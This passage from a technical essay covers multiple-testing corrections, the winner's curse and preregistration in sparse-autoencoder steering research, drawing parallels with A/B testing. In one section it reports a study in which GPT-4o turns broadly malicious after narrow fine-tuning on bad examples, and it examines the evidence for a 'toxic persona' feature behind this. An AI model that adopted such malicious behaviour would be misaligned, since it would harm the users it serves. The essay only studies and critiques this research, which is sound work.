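| Rule | Real features found, out of 50 | False findings |
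|---|---|---|
| *p* below 0.05 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR of 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Bonferroni, family-wise rate of 5% | 5 | 0.05 |

Controlling the false discovery rate suits researchers who want a shortlist for further study, because they can tolerate two false leads in 22. Someone who intends to rely on one particular feature, for example as a safety monitor, has more reason to control the family-wise error rate.

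### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure takes *m* p-values and a target *q*:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with *k* × *q* / *m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is no greater than this limit.
4. Declare the features with the *k* smallest p-values to be findings.

With ten features and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on:

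| *k* | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 to 10 | 0.29 to 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.10 | no |

The largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the procedure yields three findings. They include the feature with a p-value of 0.021, even though that p-value is above its own limit. A plain threshold of 0.05 would have given four findings, and Bonferroni at 10% one.

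The limits come from estimating the number of false findings at each cut-off. If all ten features were useless, about 10*t* of them would have p-values below a cut-off *t*. A cut-off of 0.024 therefore gives 0.24 expected false findings among the three features that pass, or 8%. A cut-off of 0.047 gives 0.47 among the four that pass, or 12%, which exceeds the target.

The number *m* has to include every feature the researchers tested, not just those they report. Suppose they test 1,000 features that have no effect, keep the ten with the smallest p-values and run the procedure on those ten. Those p-values are typically around 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.010. With *m* = 10, the limits run from 0.01 to 0.10, so all ten features would pass. Adding features that are sure to pass also causes false discoveries, because it raises *k* and loosens the limit for every other feature. This can happen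 with an SAE, which may split one concept over dozens of similar features.

Interpretability researchers already use the procedure. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applied it to the effects of zero-ablating features that respond to a single vocabulary item, in a study of 3.9 million features across six models.

### Features tested on the same prompts

The 1,000 tests in the example would not be independent. Researchers normally steer every feature on the same prompts and compare all the results with a single set of unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happens to refuse less often than usual in that set, all 1,000 features will seem to increase refusal.

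When the steered and unsteered averages are equally noisy, this shared baseline gives any two estimated effects a correlation of 0.5. The average number of false findings is still 47.5, but the number now varies widely from one experiment to the next. If the measured baseline is exactly right, about 5 of the 950 useless features will be significant. If it is off by two standard errors, about 210 will be significant, nearly all with the same sign.

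Researchers can reduce the correlation between comparisons that share a baseline by generating more baseline answers. With 1,000 features, the best split gives the baseline about √1,000 ≈ 32 times as many answers as each feature. This adds only about 3% to the total number of answers and lowers the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.03. An A/B test with many variants can likewise use a larger control group, but the extra users have to come from a limited pool of visitors.

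Other dependence between the tests remains, because features with similar directions have similar effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds for one-sided tests with normal errors if no two estimates are negatively correlated. Dividing *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* preserves the guarantee under any dependence. For 1,000 features this sum is about 7.5, so a target of 10% becomes 1.3% and the test loses much of its power.

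A permutation test on the largest statistic learns the dependence from the data instead. For each prompt, the researchers have a row of 1,000 differences between the steered and unsteered outcomes. They proceed as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each prompt. On heads, reverse the sign of the whole row.
2. Calculate a test statistic for each feature from the altered data, and record the largest one, ignoring its sign.
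3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
4. Declare any feature whose real statistic exceeds that percentile.

Reversing the signs of whole rows keeps the correlations between features but removes any consistent effect. If no feature has an effect, the chance that any of them passes is about 5%. The threshold adjusts to how correlated the features are. It is about 4.1 standard errors for 1,000 independent features, close to Bonferroni, but about 2 for 1,000 copies of one feature. The method assumes that the differences would be roughly symmetric around zero if steering had no effect.

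### E-values and tests that arrive one at a time

Another way to handle dependence is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

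For example, the null hypothesis might be that ablating a feature is no more likely to lower the correct answer's logit than to raise it. For each prompt, a gambler bets half their money that the logit will fall. Their money is multiplied by 1.5 if it falls and by 0.5 if it rises. With 18 falls in 20 prompts, the e-value is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 370.

The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *m* / (*k* × *q*). The proof that it controls the FDR takes only a few lines. If the procedure declares *R* findings, each of them has an e-value *e* of at least *m* / (*R* × *q*), so

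1/*R* ≤ *q* × *e* / *m*

Each false finding contributes 1/*R* to the false share. The false share is therefore at most *q*/*m* times the sum of the null features' e-values. Each of these e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most *m* of them, so the expected false share is at most *q*. This bound holds however the e-values are related to one another.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera built e-values from paired ablations and tested the method on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model has to end a sentence with the right person's name. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH selected six of the 89 candidate SAE features, and five of those six already had published interpretations that fit the task. For e-BH to select six features, each needs an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05) ≈ 297, so our gambler's 370 would have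 been enough. In an artificial task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

All these procedures need a complete list of tests, but companies run A/B tests one after another and have to decide on each before the next begins. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (Yang, Ramdas and colleagues, 2017) describes procedures that set each new test's threshold based on the earlier results. One rule starts with a series of thresholds that add up to *q* and multiplies each by one plus the number of findings so far. If *q* = 10% and the starting thresholds fall with the square of the test's position, the first is 0.061 and the tenth is 0.0006. After four findings, the tenth would instead be 0.003. The threshold can rise because the FDR is a share of the findings, so a longer list can include more mistakes at the same FDR.

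Interpretability research has a similar structure when a team keeps testing the features of one SAE on new behaviors. To use an online procedure, the team would need to record every test, including the failures. Dependence is also a bigger problem here. The usual guarantees require independent p-values, as Yang, Ramdas and colleagues point out, and tests that reuse the same prompts and features are not independent.

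The number of prompts per feature doesn't have to be fixed. In *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, Jamieson and Jain sample candidates adaptively, so that promising ones can receive more samples while the false discovery rate stays under control. For steering, this would mean using few prompts on features that plainly do nothing.

### Knockoffs and the claim that 75% of features are noise

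Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a different kind of FDR control on SAE features. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar examined the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an SAE for one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information relevant to the task and the rest do not.

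The method gives every feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but that the researcher generates without looking at the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from all 1,024 variables, and each feature gets the score

*W* = (size of the feature's coefficient) − (size of its knockoff's coefficient)

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have strongly positive ones. The method selects all features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest value for which

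(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

Here *t* was 0.158, and 129 features scored above it. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, because (11 + 1)/129 is about 9% and (12 + 1)/129 is just over 10%.

This is an elegant way to get a comparison group, but the paper overstates the result when it suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The FDR is the false share averaged over repetitions of the whole study, so it does not limit the false share in any one list. If a method produced nine lists with no false discoveries and one with only false discoveries, its FDR would be 10%, and a reader could not tell which kind of list they had.

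The 75% figure has a different flaw, since a feature can miss the cut-off for lack of data. Slightly more than half of the unselected features (203 of 383) had positive scores, so some real ones may be among them. In this method, "useless" also means only that a feature adds nothing once the regression has all the others. If an SAE contains two identical features for praise, neither adds anything to the other, so both count as null even though both track sentiment perfectly.

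Even the 10% average depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which, unlike SAE activations, takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero. It poorly approximates a feature like the one with the third-highest score, which was active on only 5.2% of inputs. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract, but still claims false discovery rate control regardless of the underlying distribution in the list of contributions. Knockoffs are also random, and the study used a single seed, so another draw could lead to a different set of selected features.

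Some of the supporting statistics would look impressive even if the scores were noise. The paper reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the scores of selected and unselected features and interprets it as a meaningful separation. But the method selected the features for their high scores. Splitting off the top quarter of random numbers from a normal distribution gives a d of about 2.7 with the same formula. The paper also treats features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although its method assumes that useless features will often have negative scores.

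The study's biggest limitation for steering is that its labels describe the reviews, not anything the model wrote. Selection therefore means only that a feature's activation helps predict a text's sentiment, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this need not imply causal importance. Khera ran knockoffs with a normal distribution on the same 89 features and selected none, but this doesn't show that e-values are more powerful, because the two methods tested different hypotheses.

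Guo and colleagues directly tested how far FDR control over associations helps with interventions. They selected one set of features by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a statistical importance score, and another by estimated first-order effect *α*. On held-out prompts, ablating the features chosen by *α* had the larger average effect in three of the four models, but the smaller one in Gemma 2 2B. So a list with few false associations can still be a poor choice of features to intervene on.

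### What share of features could be null?

The share of false findings depends heavily on how many of the tested features are null. Kohavi and colleagues, in their paper on misleading intuitions in A/B testing, call the probability that a significant result is false the false positive risk and calculate it as

*α π* / (*α π* + power × (1 − *π*))

In this formula *α* is the significance threshold and *π* is the share of tests in which the null is true. They set *α* to 0.025, since only the improvements among the significant results count as successes, and took the success rates from published company figures. The last row applies their formula to a hypothetical feature search:

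| Source of tests | Real effects | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |
| Hypothetical feature search | 1% | 76% | 93% |

Companies' success rates are rough estimates, but data from a testing platform are consistent with them. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments. They estimated that about 70% of the true effects were null and that 18–25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) put the null share at about 75%.

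A broad feature search could easily produce a larger share of false findings. Companies test website changes they expect to help, whereas an SAE contains features for bridges, Japanese emoticons and much else in its training text. If 70% of features were null, 13% of findings would be false at a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. If 99% were null, 86% would be false. Choosing candidates by their activations should help, but only to the extent that activations predict the effects of steering, and Guo and colleagues found that they often predict them badly. Khera's six findings among 89 candidates are not an estimate of the share of features with real effects, because small effects may have gone undetected.

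Researchers can estimate the share of null features from their own p-values. Null features' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half exceed 0.5, while features with clear effects rarely have p-values that high. If 480 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, about 960 of the features are null.

Steering along almost any direction has some effect, so if the null hypothesis is zero effect, it is false for almost every feature and almost no finding can be a false discovery. Researchers could then report a false discovery rate (FDR) near zero for a list of features with trivial effects. The FDR becomes informative when the null is that a feature's effect is below some minimum, or no greater than that of matched random directions. Similarly, in A/B testing, Yang, Ramdas and colleagues define the null as no alternative beating the current version by more than a chosen margin.

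Testing features against random directions requires many random directions, because their number limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 features and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts a single finding only if its p-value is 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 random directions. If 20 features have p-values of 0.002 or less, all 20 pass, and 499 random directions are enough. Features steered at the same level of disturbance can share one set of random directions, which keeps the computation manageable.

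### Errors of sign

Even if no effect is exactly zero, researchers can still get an effect's direction wrong. A sign error is a statistically significant result in the wrong direction, such as concluding that a feature increases refusal when it reduces refusal on average. This error matters to anyone who plans to use the feature.

Sign errors happen mainly when power is low. If the true effect is 0.2 standard errors above zero, the estimate will be significantly positive in 3.9% of experiments and significantly negative in 1.5%, so 28% of the significant results will have the wrong sign. Kohavi and colleagues cite a calculation by Gelman and Carlin that this share approaches 50% at very low power. With 80% power, sign errors practically disappear.

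The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also controls sign errors. If the tests are independent and two-sided, and no effect is exactly zero, a target of 10% keeps the expected share of findings with the wrong sign at or below 5%. Researchers can use this guarantee even if they can't agree on the smallest effect that matters. But half of all random directions also increase refusal, so researchers who know the sign of a feature's effect still need to compare it with the effects of random directions.

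### Screening on some prompts and confirming on others

Berman and Van den Bulte recommend two-stage designs for A/B tests, and these designs suit feature searches even better. In the earlier example of 1,000 features, 50 of them real, about 88 pass a first round of tests at the 5% level, of which 40 are real and 47.5 are useless. If the researchers test these again on new prompts, at the same level and with the same power, about 32 real and 2.4 useless features pass, and the share of false discoveries falls from 54% to 7%.

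Steering researchers can do better by using as many prompts in total in the second round as in the first. Each of the 88 features then gets about 11 times as many prompts as before, which raises the power to nearly 100% even at a threshold of 0.001. All 40 real features should pass, along with 0.05 useless ones on average. A website would need twice as many visitors to do this, but steering researchers can usually write or generate more prompts.

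Repeating a test on a much larger sample can change the conclusion. A marketing study with 919 visits reported that rounded buttons raised click-through rates by 55%, with a p-value of 0.037. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. They estimated increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. Some companies routinely repeat experiments in this way. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team set its significance threshold at 0.01 and repeated every experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

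The new prompts must not have been used to choose the features, the direction or the strength. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the SAEs, 20% to score the features and 20% to test the effects of ablating them. An earlier version of the experiment had used the same data to choose each feature's concept and to judge it. Guo and colleagues also used separate data, choosing features on 7,063 prompts and evaluating them on another 1,755.

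One of the largest published feature searches did its ranking and steering on the same prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why OpenAI's model GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice. They narrowed down the SAE's features in stages:

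| Stage | Features |
|---|---|
| Complete SAE | 2.1 million |
| Largest average rise in activation after fine-tuning | 1,000 |
| Most misaligned answers when steered at a fixed strength of 0.4 | 40 |
| Strongest effect after a search over 15 strengths | 10 |

The strengths are relative to the typical size of the activations. The search covered 1,000 + 40 × 15 = 1,600 combinations of feature and strength in the original model. The same 44 prompts were used to rank the features by activation and to measure the effect of steering.

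The search ranked features without testing hypotheses, so there is no false discovery rate (FDR) for the final ten. With 1,000 candidates, a few could have reached the top 40 partly because they suited these 44 prompts by chance. Running matched random directions through the same stages would show how strong the best of 1,000 looks when none of them is a feature. Retesting the features on new prompts would then show how much of each one's effect remains.

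Wang and colleagues have other evidence, which is strongest for the top-ranked feature, which they call the toxic persona. Steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which were not used in the search over strengths in the original model. When they ranked features again using the fine-tuning texts instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three features related to sarcasm were also in the top 100. Steering toward the toxic persona made the original model better at predicting all the datasets of bad advice and worse at predicting almost all the datasets of good advice. Chance on 44 prompts is very unlikely to explain all these results.

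The evidence is weaker for the features at the end of the list. Two of the ten, a feature for conflict in fiction and one for first-person narrative, did not make the top 1,000 in the second ranking. That ranking measures activation, not the effect of steering, so it doesn't refute the claims about these two features, but they are the ones most worth testing on new prompts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extended the approach to Gemma models and again steered in both directions, toward misalignment in the original models and away from it in the fine-tuned ones.

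Testing on new prompts removes only errors that vary between prompt sets. A judge that scores garbled text as malicious will do so in both rounds, so researchers should use a different judge or human raters in the second, which is practical because few features are left. They should also keep paraphrases of a question in the same round, or a feature that happens to suit that question will seem to have been confirmed.

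## Choosing layer, strength and metric after seeing results

A researcher who studies only one feature can still exaggerate its effect. Suppose they steer it at five layers and four strengths, then report whichever of the 20 combinations raised refusal most. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure won't correct for this selection if they enter only the best result, because it will adjust for one test instead of 20.

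### The winner's curse

Suppose all 20 settings have the same true effect and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and the highest will exceed the true effect by 5.6 points on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Even if the feature does nothing at any setting, there is a 40% chance that at least one setting shows a significant increase.

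Both figures assume that the 20 errors are independent. In practice, the settings usually share prompts and a baseline, so the errors are correlated. An error that raises all 20 estimates equally has no influence on which one wins. If the errors are normal and any two have correlation *ρ*, the average overstatement due to selection is

SE × *e*ₙ × √(1 − *ρ*)

where *e*ₙ is the average maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a standard error of 3 points, this gives:

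| Settings tried | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |

If researchers also choose among three outcome measures, 20 settings become 60 combinations. The best of 60 can overstate the effect by 2.3 standard errors, compared with 1.9 for the best of 20.

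Selection bias is largest when the settings are about equally good. If one setting really is 20 points better than all the others, it will be chosen nearly every time, and the estimate of its effect will be almost unbiased.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the winner's curse from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. Suppose the best available setting has a true effect of 20 points, but the researcher picks one with a true effect of 18 because its estimate came out at 23. The winner's curse is the 5 points by which the estimate exceeds the chosen setting's true effect. The regret is the 2 points lost by not choosing the best setting. In the paper's simulated experiments with two versions, picking the version with the higher raw average gave the lowest regret. A researcher who only wants the most effective setting should therefore use all the data and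 take the top scorer, and needs to correct the estimate only when reporting how large the effect is.

### Correcting the estimate

With held-out tuning, researchers choose the setting on one set of prompts and estimate its effect on another. A setting that did best by luck on the first set is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second. In an A/B test with a fixed number of visitors, splitting the data makes both the choice and the estimate noisier. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting was the best way to remove the bias from selecting the winner when the two versions had equal or similar effects, but the uncorrected estimate did best when the effects differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Steering researchers can usually recover precision by writing more prompts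 instead of cross-fitting.

The tuning set can still be too small. AxBench avoids the winner's curse by testing each chosen strength on new instructions, but it chooses the strength using only five. A choice based on so few will often be wrong, so the test score tends to understate the feature's best performance. Researchers also have to make every choice on the tuning set. A researcher who dislikes the held-out result and tries another layer is now using the held-out prompts for tuning.

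Shrinkage doesn't need a second set of prompts. It pulls each estimate toward the average over all settings:

shrunk estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average)

*w* = *V* / (*V* + SE²)

*V* is the variance of the true effects across settings, which researchers can estimate by subtracting SE² from the variance of the estimates. Suppose the estimated effects of the 20 settings average 10 points, the largest is 20, and the standard error is still 3. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5, *V* is 25 − 9 = 16, *w* is 0.64 and the largest estimate shrinks to 16.4. If their standard deviation is only 3, noise explains all the variation and the largest estimate shrinks to the average of 10. Readers can't do this calculation if they see only the result for the best setting.

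Ordinary shrinkage can shrink rare large effects too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes a method that shrinks estimates from A/B tests toward zero but lets *V* grow with the size of the observed effect. With a standard error of 3 and a *V* of 16, ordinary shrinkage turns estimates of 10 and 30 into 6.4 and 19.2. The hybrid method turns them into 7.6 and 28.9. On 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%.

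Mudd and colleagues warn that shrinkage alone is not enough when a company tests the same change several times and uses only the successful tests. The same applies to a researcher who reruns a steering experiment until it works.

Researchers can also widen the confidence intervals so that all 20 hold at once. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, or 9.1 points instead of 5.9. The interval for the winning setting is then valid however they chose that setting, though it is often wider than necessary.

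The winner's curse also affects totals and averages. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, cites work by Lee and Shen on companies that overstate the combined effect of their A/B tests by adding up the effects of only the significant ones. An average over many steered features has the same problem if each feature contributes only its best result.

### Keeping each feature's best score

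Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use such an average. They trained SAEs on the average activations of whole passages, or chunks, and compared them with SAEs trained on single tokens. For each of five kinds of SAE, they steered 1,000 features at strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. A judge compared each steered continuation with the unsteered one. It rated movement toward the feature's concept (*C*) and preservation of coherence (*H*) from 0 to 100, which gave the score

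*C* × (0.7 + 0.3 × *H*/100)

An unchanged continuation scores 50. The SAE's result is each feature's highest score, averaged over 1,000 features. Mean-Chunk, an SAE that reconstructs a passage's average activation, had the best result.

Suppose a feature has no consistent effect on its concept but changes the text at each of five strengths, so that its scores scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of its five scores will average 61.6. Testing 1,000 such features narrows the margin of error to about 0.4, but the average stays at 61.6 because every feature's best score is subject to the same upward bias. Reporting the best score can also hide harmful steering. A feature that leaves the text unchanged at strength 1 and pushes it away from the concept at every higher strength still has a best score of 50.

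Wang and colleagues call the maximum a measure of the attainable steering score. They say they simplified AxBench's method of selecting strengths, and their version drops its separate test instructions. To attain these scores, a user would have to generate an answer at every strength, have the judge score them all and keep the best.

All five SAEs went through the same search, so any inflation they share cancels out in the comparison, but some SAEs' scores may be inflated more than others'. For example, two SAEs with equally useless features could differ by 7.6 points. If one SAE's features change the text at all five strengths, it averages 61.6. If the other's features change the text only at strength 10, each feature has four scores of exactly 50 and one noisy score, and that SAE averages 54.0.

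The number of attempts also differed between features. When all five strengths left the text unchanged, Wang and colleagues tried 15, 20, 30 and 50 in turn until something changed. A feature that altered a single word at strength 10 got no extra attempts, even if 20 would have worked well. Mean-Chunk's first-place ranking may still be correct. Wang and colleagues could test it by scoring each chosen strength on a new prompt and putting matched random directions through the same search.

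### Reporting the whole strength curve

A strength curve gives the effect at every strength the researchers tried. Here are two invented features, with effects in points and a standard error of 3:

| Strength | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Feature B | 1 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Both features have a best effect of 8 points, but only feature A has similar effects at neighboring strengths. Feature B's peak may be luck, or it may be real but narrow. The researchers could find out which by testing strengths 5, 6 and 7 on new prompts.

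Ronge and colleagues found narrow ranges of this kind when they steered Llama 3.1. They steered with a feature labeled as referring to coffee's effects on health and had the model continue "My favorite drink is". The unsteered model wrote about margaritas. At a strength of 5 it named coffee, at 6 it named hot tea and then coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2. Other features had no visible effect below 10, so a researcher who tested them only at 5 would have concluded that they did nothing.

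Steering worked best in the middle layers, while early layers tended to give chaotic text and late ones had little effect. Across the model's 32 layers, Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee, so anyone making a claim about "the coffee feature" has already chosen one of many. Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee" but steered the model differently. One of them responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". If they had tested it only on prompts about drinks, they could easily have mistaken it for a coffee feature.

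These are individual examples, generated with one random seed at a temperature of 0.5, so some of the change between strengths 5 and 6 could come from sampling. The examples also can't show how common such sensitivity is. But readers of a paper that reported only strength 5 wouldn't know about the change at strength 6.

A strength curve should include the strengths that failed and express every strength relative to the typical size of the activations. At each strength, it should also show the guardrail metrics and the results for matched random directions.

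### A fragile finding or one mechanism?

When results change with the settings, the finding may be an artifact of the analysis, or the model may have one mechanism that researchers can reach in several ways. Two 2026 studies of circuits support opposite interpretations.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same explanation of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric and the size threshold. Each option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a simple statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "the behavior depends on a few components in late layers."

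The flip rate is the probability that two analyses give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of analyses and *n*꜀ is the number that give statement *c*. The most common statement, with 41% of the analyses, put the behavior in early layers. The next, with 28%, put it in late layers.

| What Mahale held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
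| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Standardizing any one of the seven choices leaves most of the disagreement in place. Circuit size, which results from those choices, matters far more. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so much of the headline figure comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. With size fixed, random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered circuits did carry information. But when Mahale also removed size from the statements, the discovered circuits still disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time.

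In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the search method fixed and varied the input. In their main task, the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to copy D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They ran each search three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

To avoid tuning on the comparison itself, Makou and colleagues chose each model's pruning threshold on the control condition, applied it to all five conditions and evaluated the circuits on separate test data.

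The circuits looked different, with an average overlap in the largest model of 0.39 between two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.37 between two from different bands. Makou and colleagues then started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those the search had selected for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The benefit should not have transferred so well if the added edges computed something specific to rare or common words. Swapping internal activations between bands also made the output follow the swapped-in example at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference.

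Mahale treats this as the strongest objection to his study, since his analyses might likewise have found interchangeable versions of one mechanism. He answers it with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two of his circuits agreed in 60% of cases on whether an example was right or wrong, but *κ* was only 0.015. They were right about equally often, but not on the same examples.

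The same correction weakens one of Makou and colleagues' supporting figures. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits were right about 88–96% of the time on their own band, and at those accuracies two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples. The transfer and swapping experiments are much better evidence for a shared mechanism.

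Mahale's low *κ* isn't decisive either, because many of his circuits barely did the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. Two circuits that both fail to capture a mechanism are likely to disagree. Mahale used gradient-based search methods. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these on their copying task, its circuits reached at most 15% accuracy in the larger models, compared with 88–96% for their main method at the same size. The two studies are therefore compatible, since circuits that work may share one mechanism even though many defensible settings produce circuits that don't work. Neither study shows how widely this holds, because Mahale tested one model on one task, and Makou and colleagues tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on two narrow tasks.

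Sensitivity to layer or strength doesn't by itself refute a steering claim. Researchers should first drop the settings that damage the model or leave its behavior unchanged, and report how many they dropped. They can then check whether the remaining settings change the model's behavior on the same prompts more often than expected by chance.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated analysis plan before collecting results. For a steering experiment, researchers would list the feature, the layers and strengths, the token positions, the prompts, the judge's instructions and the main outcome. They would also state how they will choose among settings and which answers they will exclude.

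Mahale preregistered his study by committing the plan to a public repository before the main run. He also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. He set the threshold for instability at a flip rate of 20% and logged each deviation from the plan, noting whether he made it before or after seeing the affected result. Kendiukhov also preregistered his galaxy study, including its steering strength.

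Preregistering a metric doesn't make it a good one. One of Mahale's preregistered tests was whether the statements disagreed more than the circuits' behavior did, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, but it was under 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. He reported both results, so readers can see that the planned figure is misleading.

Preregistration is also easier to evade in steering research than in A/B testing. An A/B test needs days or weeks of live traffic, but a researcher can run a steering experiment in an afternoon and then register the setup that worked. Having someone else write the test prompts after the plan is public helps prevent this.

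### When tuning is legitimate

Researchers who claim only that steering *can* work are free to search for a setting where it does. One working example is enough, whether they tried three settings or 3,000 to find it. Researchers also need to tune the settings before concluding that a feature has no effect, as the features that needed a strength of 10 show.

But the best result from the search doesn't yet show that steering works, because the best of 20 useless settings also looks 5.6 points better than no steering. The researchers have to test the chosen setting again on new prompts. If the effect appears there too, the number of settings they tried is no longer a reason to doubt it.

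The search over settings still matters when a paper claims more than that some setting works. If steering works at one setting in 20, readers need to know that before they rely on it in another model or context. If the claim is that this feature in particular controls the behavior, random directions should be tuned over the same 20 settings. Otherwise, the feature may beat them because it was tuned and they weren't.

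## Stopping the experiment when the result looks good

A preregistered plan may specify the feature, layer, strength and metric but leave out the number of prompts. Suppose a researcher steers on 100 prompts, gets a p-value of 0.09, adds 100 more and gets 0.04. This is optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far. The second p-value is too small because its calculation assumes the researcher would have run exactly 200 prompts whatever the results on the first 100.

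### Why repeated looks inflate false positives

The false positive rate of a 5% test rises with every extra look at the growing sample. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall rates for equally spaced looks when there is no effect:

| Looks at the data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 53% |

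Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Ten looks at one growing sample have a lower chance because each look shares most of its data with the one before, but the chance still rises toward 100% as the looks continue. When there is no effect, the estimate and its standard error both shrink toward zero as the sample grows, so their ratio keeps fluctuating and eventually passes 1.96.

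Stopping early also exaggerates real effects. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is 5 points after 100 prompts. If a researcher stops there with a significant result, the estimated effect is at least 9.8 points, even if the true effect is 2. After 1,000 prompts, the smallest significant effect is 3.1 points.

### What online platforms found and did

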